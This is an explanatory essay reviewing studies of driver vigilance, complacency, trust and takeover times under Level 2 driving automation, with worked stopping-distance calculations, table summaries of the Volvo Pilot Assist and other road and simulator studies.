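In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues tested whether drivers of production cars become less vigilant over time. Participants drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, both manually and with the Level 2 system on, while performing a detection task. In the standard version of this task, a light or a vibration comes every three to five seconds and the driver presses a button in response. The researchers recorded response times over eight consecutive periods. Performance declined with time in both modes, but more with automation on. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and the researchers attribute the differences between cars to the design of their interfaces.

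These results are in the same direction as Greenlee's comparison with manual driving, but Greenlee's participants looked for hazards, while Biondi's responded to an artificial signal unrelated to the car's behavior. Responses to that signal can be used to estimate drivers' alertness, but not the share of hazards they catch.

Even the estimate of alertness depends on a disputed interpretation. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2020), University of Utah researchers tested 71 drivers on two interstates. They too found slower responses and fewer hits on the detection task under automation, but concluded that the drivers were paying *more* attention to the road, which left less for the task. Recordings of brain activity supported this conclusion, because alpha waves, which tend to strengthen when attention lapses, were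 weaker under automation. McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues' *This is your brain on autopilot* (2023) also reports on 71 drivers on two Utah interstates, in the same four car models that Biondi and colleagues used.

A slow response can thus mean that the driver is drowsy or busy. Fatigue seems the better explanation for Biondi's drivers, whose responses slowed across eight periods. Close attention to the road would explain this only if they had become steadily more absorbed in supervising as the drive went on, and more so than when they were steering themselves. New users might do that for a few minutes. The Utah result may still be right about the average level of attention early on, when the system is new and a little alarming.

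Longer experience does seem to affect drivers' attention. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, tested newcomers to Level 2 before and after lending them the car for six to eight weeks. At first, the detection task suggested that drivers attended more to the road with automation than without it. By the second test, attention under automation had fallen significantly on the simpler stretch of highway. Brain recordings showed no such decline, and on video the drivers looked no more tired or fidgety than in manual driving. In surveys, though, they reported growing more comfortable letting their minds wander.

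Newer work has not settled the matter. Scanlon and colleagues had 28 people drive a simulator manually for an hour and supervise its automation for another. Eye closure and brain signs of fatigue increased over time in both modes and were higher under automation. On the hazard task, neither time nor mode had a significant effect by itself, but the two interacted. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no difference in mental workload between manual and Level 2 driving. That counts against the idea that automation always leaves drivers underloaded, but an average over a whole drive can hide a decline during it.

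The most optimistic road evidence comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It covers 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, including 8,729 "tricky situations". According to *MIT Study*, a Slashdot post by Rei, drivers anticipated 90.6% of these situations and responded promptly in another 4.5%, and none involved a slow response or a miss. The MIT researchers concluded that drivers maintained "functional vigilance".

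The researchers looked for tricky situations among disengagements, so the sample left out any error that the driver missed and the car recovered from. Zero misses in 8,729 cases therefore can't be taken at face value as a miss rate below about 0.04%, which would be far better than the worked example requires. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users* also criticized the study for neglecting the most important human-factors questions. The MIT data show that owners intervene early in many situations they can see coming, but not how many errors drivers missed or whether they missed more after an uneventful hour.

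### From the simulator to the highway

These experiments differ from ordinary driving most in how often hazards occur. Greenlee's 2019 participants met a hazard about every 40 to 75 seconds, and Mishler and Chen's met them about as often. That is at least 12,000 times as often as the dangerous errors in the worked example, which occur once every 250 hours. Since people miss rare targets more often, the experiments probably understate the miss rate on the road. The detection task in Biondi's study has the same problem, because a buzz every few seconds gives a drowsy driver something to do.

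The hazards bias the results the other way. A real error may unfold over several seconds, with the car drifting, braking late or creeping forward, and the driver can feel it as well as see it. A vehicle that appears for a third of a second in fog is much easier to miss. Missing a hazard in a simulator also puts no one in danger and doesn't lose a student course credit, so participants may let their attention slip further than they would on a real road at 70 mph.

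The participants' youth could bias the results either way. People of 20 generally react faster than older drivers, which would make the results too favorable, but they have little driving experience to help them anticipate trouble. Greenlee's 2019 participants also had to hand over their phones and watches. This removed distractions that car owners choose for themselves, but also music and conversation that might have kept the participants awake. In the Utah tests, a researcher sat in the passenger seat, and most people behave better when watched.

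A driver's alertness declines quickly enough to affect a half-hour commute, but a ten-minute errand may end before it has dropped much.

City driving is harder to judge, because the road studies here concern highway driving or the older Autopilot, not a system that drives whole routes. A car that turns, yields and stops for pedestrians gives its supervisor more to look at. Strayer and colleagues found the loss of attention on the simpler stretch of highway, so busier streets might help drivers stay attentive. But Greenlee's drivers detected fewer hazards when there was more to inspect. FSD drivers may therefore be less bored in the city than on the highway and still miss more hazards.

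## How trust in the system changes what drivers do

Drowsiness can wear off between trips, but drivers remember how the car behaved. If it handled the last few commutes, there seems less reason to watch it closely on the next one. Psychologists call this *automation complacency*, which means checking an automated system less because it has usually worked. The term sounds critical, but much of this behavior is a fairly sensible response to what the driver has seen.

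### From the control room to the cockpit

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) deals mainly with industrial plants, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including checking that the automation works. Bainbridge argued that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

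Checking is also hard in principle. The plant has a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than the operator, so the operator cannot verify each one and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A supervising driver is somewhat better off, since most adults know what good driving looks like. But Bainbridge's point about practice applies to drivers too. Operators take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal, after hardly using that skill for a long time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training, whereas car buyers can start supervising without any.

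Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is too late to correct. A driving network that fails silently does not show the driver that something is wrong.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people on a computer flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first. In it, 24 adults did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute period. When the routine caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the problem within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and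 the participant had ten seconds to spot the faulty gauge and press a key. Participants knew that these silent failures would happen.

For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, and it caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Both groups performed about equally at first, but from the second ten-minute block onward the constant-reliability group detected significantly fewer failures. The changing-reliability group was soon catching more than 80%. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

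People whose automated routine caught 14 in 16 failures did no worse than people whose routine caught 9 in 16, so the harm came from constant reliability, whatever its level. The researchers suggest that people form an opinion of a device early and stop revising it if nothing prompts them to. Complacency also appeared only when people had other tasks to do. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the gauges to watch, the participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

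A Level 2 driver's only official task is to supervise the system. Vigilance experiments show that detection can decline even when people have a single task, but the cockpit results suggest that supervision gets much worse once the driver takes on a second one. Nobody assigns drivers a second task, so the harm from complacency depends largely on whether they choose to take one on.

### What an uneventful trip teaches

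Take the system from the worked example, which makes one dangerous error per 10,000 miles, or one per 500 trips of 20 miles. After 100 trips, about 82% of drivers will not have seen one. Suppose a driver starts with no opinion and learns purely by counting. A standard formula for this kind of learning is:

*estimated chance of an error on the next trip = (errors seen + 1) ÷ (trips + 2)*

After 100 trips without a failure, the driver estimates the failure rate at about 1%, five times the true rate of 0.2%. The driver is underestimating the car's reliability, but may still see little reason to keep watching.

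This happens because a single lapse is very unlikely to cause harm. At 40 mph the system makes one such error every 250 hours, so if glances and errors are independent, the chance that an error begins during a given two-second glance at a phone is about 1 in 450,000. A driver who takes 100 such glances a day will go about 12 years, on average, before an error begins during one. Among a million such drivers, about 220 errors a day will begin while the driver is looking at the phone. Almost all of those drivers will have concluded from long experience that a quick look is harmless.

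Drivers who know the system's limits can still rely on it too much. According to the NTSB, the driver in the San Antonio BlueCruise crash understood what the system could and could not do, yet spent about four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the center screen for directions to a charging station. The investigators attributed this to overreliance and complacency.

Real drivers also learn from the car's small errors, such as a clumsy lane change or a needless stop, which remind them that it can make mistakes. Updates presumably remove many of these errors along with the dangerous ones, so drivers get fewer of these useful reminders.

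### A month in a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, worked with MIT's AgeLab to film new users and see how their behavior changed over time. Volunteers in Massachusetts borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering and requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covers the first ten volunteers. At the start, they were about equally attentive with and without automation. According to a later correction, after a month with Pilot Assist they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

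Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers, in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. The preprint, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), gives the full figures. Trained analysts marked every visual-manual activity in the video, meaning anything that typically occupies the eyes and hands, such as holding a phone, using the car's controls, eating or grooming. The table shows the share of highway driving time spent on these activities.

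| Drivers | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10), original software | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| Group B (10), after a 2017 update | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| Group C (9), after a 2018 update | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

At first, groups A and B were more careful with the automation than without it, but by the end they were less careful. This pattern is what we would expect if trust grew, but the last column gives reason for caution. In the second fortnight, group A used Pilot Assist for only about one hour and group B for about 36 minutes. Group B's 24.7% is therefore only about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on eating, grooming and similar activities.

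Group A consists of the same ten drivers as the earlier study, and its main results look weaker in the longer paper. The odds of visual-manual activity with Pilot Assist were 3.3 times as high in weeks 3 and 4 as in weeks 1 and 2, but the increase is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 11.2). The figure of 17 seems to belong to a different comparison. In the preprint, the odds of having both hands off the wheel during weeks 3 and 4 were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, and about 9.5 times as high as with Pilot Assist in weeks 1 and 2.

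Most of the data comes from Group C, whose drivers showed no careful period at the start. From the first two weeks, they were doing something besides driving about a third of the time that Pilot Assist was on. They drove the same two Volvos with newer software. After the 2017 update, the automated steering stayed on through curves and past exits where it had previously switched off, and the 2018 update added more urgent warnings to hold the wheel.

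The better system may not be why drivers were less attentive, because the researchers had also changed how they recruited and trained people. Group C's members had to drive at least 100 highway miles a week, and their training emphasized the benefits of the automation, while groups A and B had mostly been taught where it works and what its limits are. Reagan says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the team couldn't be sure the software explained the differences. The published paper suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system performs well may have led to distraction sooner. The training could matter as much, and a sales pitch is probably more like group C's training than group A's.

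### Eyes off the road

Glances are a more direct measure of attention than activities, because a driver can hold a phone and still watch the traffic. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) summarizes three earlier studies. In Morando and colleagues' study of Tesla Autopilot, drivers looked at the road 76% of the time in manual driving and 64% with the automation on. The share of time they spent looking elsewhere rose by half, from 24% to 36%. Gaspar and Carney, who studied everyday driving, and Noble and colleagues also found that drivers spent more time looking away from the road ahead under partial automation.

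Drivers who look away from the road may be scanning idly or paying attention to something else. Jalal Eddine and colleagues tried to distinguish the two in a simulator study of 27 people. Each participant drove for about ten minutes manually and ten minutes with automation, past billboards showing well-known brand logos, and then took a surprise memory test. Participants looked at more billboards during the automated drive and recognized more of them, so they had taken in what they saw. The researchers conclude that automation shifts attention from supervision to roadside objects. However, the road was straight, with no car ahead and nothing to correct, so the billboards were probably the most interesting things in sight. The test also did not measure whether drivers who pay more attention to the roadside might notice a child on the sidewalk sooner.

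Owners describe their own behavior similarly. Reuters' *Many U.S. drivers treat partially automated cars as self-driving* (2022) covers an IIHS survey by Mueller and colleagues of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. These drivers said they were more likely to do things like eat or text while using the system than while driving unassisted. Such surveys can't establish how often people text, but respondents have little reason to exaggerate behavior that goes against the manual.

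Some drivers misuse Level 2 systems even though they understand them. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, discuss 103 interviews that Nordhoff and colleagues held with users of Autopilot and the FSD beta. Some users knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or unclear about its limits. Better instructions might help the second group but would do little for a driver who has read the manual and decided, after a year without trouble, that it is too cautious.

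### Studies that found attentive drivers

The MIT study of Autopilot by Fridman and colleagues conflicts with this evidence. It found "functional vigilance" among owners, but its sample excluded errors that the driver missed and that didn't lead to a crash. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) also conflicts with it and is harder to dismiss. The researchers lent cars from Tesla, Volvo, Nissan and Cadillac for six to eight weeks to 30 Utah commuters who had never used Level 2. Analysts coded 124 hours of driving with automation on, about four times as much as in all three Volvo groups combined.

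Comparing automated with manual driving can mislead because drivers choose when to switch the automation on. They may choose easy stretches, where they would pick up a phone anyway. To account for this, Cooper and colleagues told participants not to use the automation on one random day each week. The researchers could then compare automated driving with both the manual driving participants chose to do and the manual driving they did on days when they had been told not to use the automation.

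The difference in secondary tasks depended on which manual driving was used for comparison. Drivers texted more and did more secondary tasks overall with automation than on stretches where they had chosen to drive manually. Compared with days when they had to drive manually, the only significant increase was in listening to the radio. Drivers also used the automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather or construction zones, which supports the idea that road conditions explain part of the difference.

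If anything, the study's design should have made automation look worse. Drivers used automation disproportionately on easy stretches, while the days when they had to drive manually also included hard stretches, where they presumably put their phones down. But with only 30 drivers, there may still be a real difference even though the measured one was not significant. Average texting on the compulsory manual days fell between the level under automation and the level when drivers chose to drive manually.

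### Why the findings differ

The same objection applies to the Volvo study, where drivers also chose when to use Pilot Assist. Their choices could explain some of the gap between automated and manual driving, though they explain less of the change over time in groups A and B. But manual drivers in groups A and C also became more distracted over the month, and Cooper's participants used their phones more each week whether or not the automation was on. Texting was exceptionally rare in their first week. Some of the apparent growth in trust in the automation may be drivers getting used to an unfamiliar car or forgetting about the camera.

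The make of car cannot be the whole explanation, because nine of Cooper and colleagues' participants also drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist. How participants were selected and prepared may matter more. The Utah participants had clean driving records and received thorough instruction and an hour of coached practice on the road. MIT studied Tesla owners in their own cars, who had chosen the system and had time to learn where it performs poorly.

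The studies also measured different things. The MIT researchers examined how drivers behaved around the moment they took over, Reagan's team examined what drivers had in their hands, Morando's where they looked, and Cooper's which tasks they did. In the Utah study, system warnings became more frequent over the weeks and reached almost two a minute for some drivers. Cooper and colleagues interpret this partly as drivers testing the system's limits. But in every vehicle except the Cadillac, too little force on the steering wheel triggered the warnings, so the increase shows that drivers held the wheel more loosely, not necessarily that they looked away.

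The MIT and Reagan findings are compatible if drivers pay more attention when the road looks difficult. Such a driver reads messages on an empty interstate, puts the phone away when brake lights appear, and handles nearly every visibly tricky situation. The same driver would appear vigilant in MIT's data and distracted a third of the time in Reagan's.

This habit works well as long as the car's errors occur in places that look difficult. It doesn't protect against an error on a stretch of road that looks easy and where the car has always driven well. A learned driving policy can make such errors, as Tesla warns in its manual.

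Even if supervising drivers are no more distracted than they are in manual driving, they may fall well short of the catch rate that the worked example requires. In the Volvo study, visual-manual activities took up between 10% and 19% of manual driving time. People can manage this in manual driving because they choose when to do these activities, and because they are steering and know what the car is about to do.

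### Whether reliability itself lowers attention

None of the field studies varied only how often the system failed, but a simulator experiment came closer. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), 48 people drove through a simulated suburb in a car whose automatic braking either missed some hazards, worked perfectly or braked when there was nothing there. The paper calls the car Level 3, but the drivers had to monitor the braking for failures, as Level 2 drivers do. Drivers were more vigilant with the less sensitive braking systems and coped better when the system failed in a potentially fatal situation. Automating more of the driving made them perform worse, whichever kind of error they had seen.

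The result supports the idea that a flawless record makes people careless, but the type of error also mattered. Unnecessary braking did not keep drivers as alert as missed hazards did. A plausible reason is that a car that brakes too often seems overcautious, while one that misses a hazard shows its driver that it might not brake at all. If so, developers who tune a system to avoid misses, and accept some unnecessary braking as a result, would remove the errors that best keep drivers watching.

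The braking experiment suggests that *a*, the exponent for how steeply the miss rate rises as errors become rarer, is above zero, but it doesn't show whether *a* is 0.3 or 1.3. The cockpit experiment suggests a value near zero over a narrow range. Participants with the more reliable routine had to catch two malfunctions every ten minutes instead of seven, and the share they missed was not significantly larger. But the groups were small, and a failure every five minutes is 3,000 times as frequent as one every 250 hours. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that complacency could limit performance at reliabilities of 99% or more, which they had not tested.

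For cars, constancy may be the better guide to how much drivers check. A system that handles one junction well and the next badly resembles the changing routine, so its drivers have reason to keep checking. As updates make it uniformly good, it becomes more like the constant routine. A driver's miss rate could therefore rise suddenly instead of gradually, once the last regular annoyances disappear. No road study has yet followed drivers through that change with a system that drives whole routes.

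Deliberately adding errors to keep drivers alert is not an option on public roads. Bainbridge rejected the idea even for industrial plants, because operators would stop trusting the system.

### Keeping the driver's hands in the task

Bainbridge described a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone actively in control can do. For industrial plants, Bainbridge suggested leaving the operator some of the control through a short period of manual work in every shift. Parasuraman and colleagues tested a similar approach in another experiment with 24 young adults, who alternated between ten minutes with one of three tasks automated and ten minutes with all three manual. Returning to manual control caused no lasting loss of performance. But participants reported only 25% to 50% of the small irregularities in the automated task, so alternating maintained their skill but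 did not make them thorough supervisors.

In shared steering, the driver and the system turn the wheel together. Many lane-centering systems switch off when the driver steers, so drivers who want the assistance learn to leave the wheel alone. A shared-steering system stays on and adds its own force to the driver's. The driver keeps making small corrections, feels through the wheel which way the system is steering, and notices if it pushes the wrong way. If the system fails, the driver is already holding the wheel and steering.

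Reagan and colleagues recommend combining cooperative steering with reminders that respond to the driver's eyes and hands. Reminders alone have a weakness because drivers can learn their timing, as many first-time Autopilot users in another IIHS study quickly did. Volvo's software updates provide a partial test of cooperative steering, because they let drivers steer more before lane centering switched off. Volvo intended this change to keep drivers involved. The average spell with both hands off the wheel lasted about four seconds in group C, compared with 11 seconds in group A during its second fortnight. Volvo regards the shorter spells as the expected result of the changes, but more urgent hands-on warnings were introduced in the same period and may be the cause.

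Yet group C was also the most distracted of the three. Group B is an even clearer example. Its drivers touched the wheel almost all the time while using Pilot Assist, but still spent a quarter of their automated driving time in the second two weeks on other activities. A driver with one hand on the wheel can still eat with the other. Shared steering requires the driver to steer as well as touch the wheel, but people steer familiar highways by habit every day while thinking about something else.

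Shared steering also works only where the driver has to hold the wheel. BlueCruise and Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off it, and Tesla now checks FSD drivers mainly by camera. To adopt shared steering, a manufacturer would have to give up a feature that customers pay for. Drivers also can't feel through the wheel how the system is controlling the accelerator and brakes. In the fatal BlueCruise crashes, a driver sharing the steering would have felt the car holding its lane correctly.

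## Noticing a failure and taking over in time

Even a driver who is wide awake and looking at the road needs time to correct an error. When brake lights come on ahead, someone driving manually lifts a foot off the accelerator almost without thinking, but a supervising driver first has to judge whether the car will slow down by itself.

### The steps of a takeover

After a silent failure, the driver has to see the hazard, realize that the car will not handle it, decide what to do, move hands or feet to the controls, and bring the car back under stable control.

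Drivers take longer to see a hazard when they are looking elsewhere, when it is dark, or when something blocks their view. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, measured the effect of darkness in a University of Leeds simulator. Drivers took 1.85 seconds by day and 2.30 seconds after dark to first look at a pedestrian who was about to cross from the left. Darkness made no significant difference for a faster pedestrian from the right or for an oncoming car with its turn signal on.

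Drivers take longer to realize that the car will not respond if they trust it or if it normally brakes late. They may then have to choose between braking and steering, which is harder if they have not recently checked the mirrors to see whether the next lane is free. They also take longer to reach the wheel if their hands are in their lap or holding a phone.

The driver may also steer badly after taking over. In manual driving, the eyes continuously guide the hands, and Lee and colleagues describe how automatic steering breaks this link. In an experiment they cite, drivers who had just taken over from automatic steering avoided an obstacle less smoothly than manual drivers and swung farther to the side. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes another study in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing more to prevent a collision. Most of this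 evidence comes from simulators, and in *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how far it applies to real roads.

### How long drivers take after a warning

Most takeover experiments start with a takeover request, a sound or message that tells the driver to resume control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over while they were either monitoring the car or reading. There was no emergency, and *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* notes that there was no time limit. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and takeovers were slower and more variable when drivers were reading. Someone who takes 25 seconds when nothing is urgent could presumably react faster in an emergency, so the long times partly reflect drivers taking over at a comfortable pace.

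The largest synthesis is a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports the meta-analysis's average takeover time as 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, with averages in individual cases ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down, and age had no consistent effect.

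Liang and colleagues also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Much of the difference is probably because the manufacturers used professional test drivers, who know their job is to catch errors.

The average takeover time is a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Takeover times are typically right-skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the rest. Suppose they follow a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed shape, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Half of drivers would then act within 2.4 seconds, but one in 20 would need more than 5.5 seconds and one in 100 more than 7.7. To match the catch rate in the earlier worked example, with 99.8% of drivers acting in time, drivers would need about ten seconds before the last moment to start braking.

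The measured time also ends early, because Liang and colleagues count only up to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. The car is still moving at nearly full speed then. From studies that recommended a time budget, they calculated that drivers needed an average of six seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Many experiments give drivers only seven seconds in total, which some researchers consider too short.

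These figures mostly describe Level 3, whereas Level 2 does not guarantee a takeover request. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road instead of reading, which should make their response faster. But a driver who gets a takeover request also learns that something is wrong and that the car will not deal with it. Without a request, the driver has to work out both, and the 2.72 seconds does not include most of the time that takes.

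When a warning does come, it can be too late to help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-car tests in which two cars requested a takeover only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lanes. A driver relying on the warning would have had about a fifth of the time an average takeover takes.

### A stopped car at 75 mph

Whether a given takeover time is short enough depends on the time budget, the time between the first sign of a failure and the last moment at which the driver can still avoid a crash. Suppose a car is traveling at 75 mph (33.5 m/s) toward a stopped vehicle, and the driver can brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance needed to stop is:

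*stopping distance = speed × takeover time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)*

The braking itself takes 80 meters, and each second before it adds another 33.5 meters.

| Takeover time | Distance needed to stop | Travel time to the obstacle at 75 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 114 m | 3.4 seconds |
| 2.5 seconds | 164 m | 4.9 seconds |
| 5.5 seconds | 264 m | 7.9 seconds |

If the stopped vehicle comes into view 114 meters ahead, a driver who brakes after one second, as in the first row, stops just in time. A driver who brakes after 2.5 seconds, as in the second row, hits it at about 59 mph.

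On a clear day, a driver can see a stopped vehicle from much farther away than 164 meters, but it is hard to know when to stop waiting for the car to brake. If the automation normally slows at 3 m/s², it begins braking 187 meters from the obstacle. A driver who waits until that point, sees that the car isn't braking and takes 2.5 seconds to act has 23 meters to spare, enough for 0.7 seconds of further delay. If the automation normally slows at 4 m/s², it begins braking at 140 meters. A driver who waits until then and takes 2.5 seconds to act will hit the obstacle at about 41 mph.

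The driver can avoid this by braking earlier, but that means overriding the car before it has done anything wrong. Someone who did so at every line of stopped traffic would get little use out of the system. In practice, drivers have to learn how late the car usually brakes and how much later is too late, and a software update can change when the car brakes.

Other traffic can also hide the obstacle. At a two-second following distance, the car ahead is 67 meters away. If it swerves around a stopped vehicle at the last moment, the driver behind could not stop in time even with an instant reaction, because braking alone takes 80 meters. The driver would also have to steer around the stopped vehicle.

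### A sudden swerve in the city

City speeds are lower, but a steering error can leave the driver much less time. If the car suddenly steers toward a cyclist one meter to its side, with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², about that of a brisk turn, it covers the meter in 0.8 seconds.

The driver has to act sooner than that, because the car continues to move sideways until steering in the opposite direction has cancelled its sideways speed. If the driver steers back as hard as the car swerved, the total sideways movement is:

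*sideways movement = sideways acceleration × (takeover time)²*

To keep this below one meter, the driver must start correcting within 0.58 seconds, but the shortest average time in the meta-analysis was 0.69 seconds. Even with two meters to spare, the limit is only 0.8 seconds.

Some drivers would react quickly enough to catch an abrupt error of this kind after it starts, especially with their hands already on the wheel, but a safety argument can't assume that most would. It has to rely on the system almost never making such errors near other road users, or on drivers taking over beforehand in places where they expect trouble. A slower error, such as drifting toward the curb, gives the driver a much better chance.

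### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

The calculations so far assume that a driver who sees the danger will start to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. Participants supervised a car that drove very reliably for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond.

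In a study by Victor and colleagues, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an object they were looking at. Reminders to supervise had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits and the drivers' own responsibility prevented the crashes. The researchers conclude that the drivers expected the car to act, and that supervision depends on understanding the need to intervene as well as on looking.

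*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) examined how 76 drivers responded in this test. Drivers with high trust in the automation tended to respond late, as did those who crashed. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded.

The 28% figure is not a miss rate for cars on the road. With 76 drivers, the true share for this test could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. Some drivers may have decided that they did not need to swerve for a garbage bag, and people on a test track can reasonably assume that the researchers will not let them get hurt. The researchers also only simulated the automation, in what is called a "Wizard of Oz" setup, so the participants had no experience of a particular product's weaknesses.

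But the test was realistic in a way that most simulator studies are not, because the car made no mistakes for half an hour before the failure. Some conditions also favored the drivers, who were looking at the road, had received clear instructions and had been supervising for only that half hour. More than a quarter of them still crashed, even though a camera that checked only where they were looking would have rated them attentive.

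### Silent failures in a simulated city

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures on city streets. Forty-eight drivers familiar with driving automation each supervised a simulated car through six failures. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board. In others, a parked car pulled into the lane or the road ahead was under construction. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for about ten seconds before the collision.

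Drivers did not take over in 32 of 218 recorded events, or about 15%. When they did, they often took over late, on average 1.1 seconds before the collision. This lead time was about 0.6 seconds shorter in darkness, and about 1.1 seconds shorter for hazards that were hidden at first than for visible ones. The odds that a driver would take over were also roughly 15 times lower at night than by day, though this estimate is imprecise because there were so few failures.

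The true miss rate in these scenes was probably higher than 15%. The simulator paused as soon as a driver braked or steered enough, and the researchers counted this as a success without testing whether the driver would have avoided the crash. To stop from 30 mph at 7 m/s², a car must start braking about 0.96 seconds before it would reach a fixed obstacle. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds, so many of the takeovers counted as successes must have been close to that limit or past it. Braking late could still reduce the impact or give a pedestrian time to get clear.

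The participants were also better prepared than ordinary drivers, because they practiced on a silent failure beforehand and then had six more in one trip. But as in other simulator studies, nobody was in real danger.

### Showing the driver what the car has detected

Wang and colleagues mainly tested whether information projected onto the view of the road could help drivers notice silent failures. Each driver saw colored boxes around the objects the system had detected, a green line along the path it planned to take, both, or neither. When the system failed, the box around the hazard was missing or the green line ran straight into the hazard.

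In this design, a missing box is also a clue. Drivers who saw only the boxes reported better awareness of the situation than those who saw nothing extra or those who saw both the boxes and the path. Showing both may have cluttered the view.

Drivers who saw the planned path, with or without boxes, trusted the system more, by about 16 to 21 points on a scale where the average rating was 46. Their awareness did not rise as clearly, so the green line may reassure drivers more than it informs them. The added trust is worrying because the system was failing repeatedly, and in the Volvo test high trust was associated with late responses.

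None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising drivers' awareness, which was associated with more takeovers. But drivers rated their own awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had intervened, and catching a failure may have led them to give a higher rating. The experiment supports further work on displays of detected objects, but it does not show that they prevent crashes.

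This kind of display might also help drivers less in a production car than the simulator results suggest. Wang and colleagues placed the boxes directly over the road scene, while Tesla shows the car's surroundings on a touchscreen, so drivers have to look away from the road to check whether the screen is missing an object.

### Seeing as early but acting later

Lee and colleagues tracked where drivers looked as well as when they braked or steered, to separate noticing a hazard from responding to it. Their 48 participants, aged 25 to 63, each drove through a simulated urban area four times, by day and after dark, manually and with hands-off Level 2. They met a hazard or a possible hazard about once a minute. The speed limit was 30 mph, and the drivers knew that the automation could not respond to any hazard.

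Under automation, drivers looked at the hazards as early as in manual driving, and about half a second earlier for one pedestrian who stopped before the curb. But they acted later. The table shows when they first braked or steered, measured from the moment a possible hazard became an actual one.

| Hazard | Manual driving | Hands-off Level 2 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
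| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 meters during a one-second delay. That delay used up half the available time for the pedestrian from the left, who crossed with two seconds left before a collision. Lighting had no significant effect on when drivers acted.

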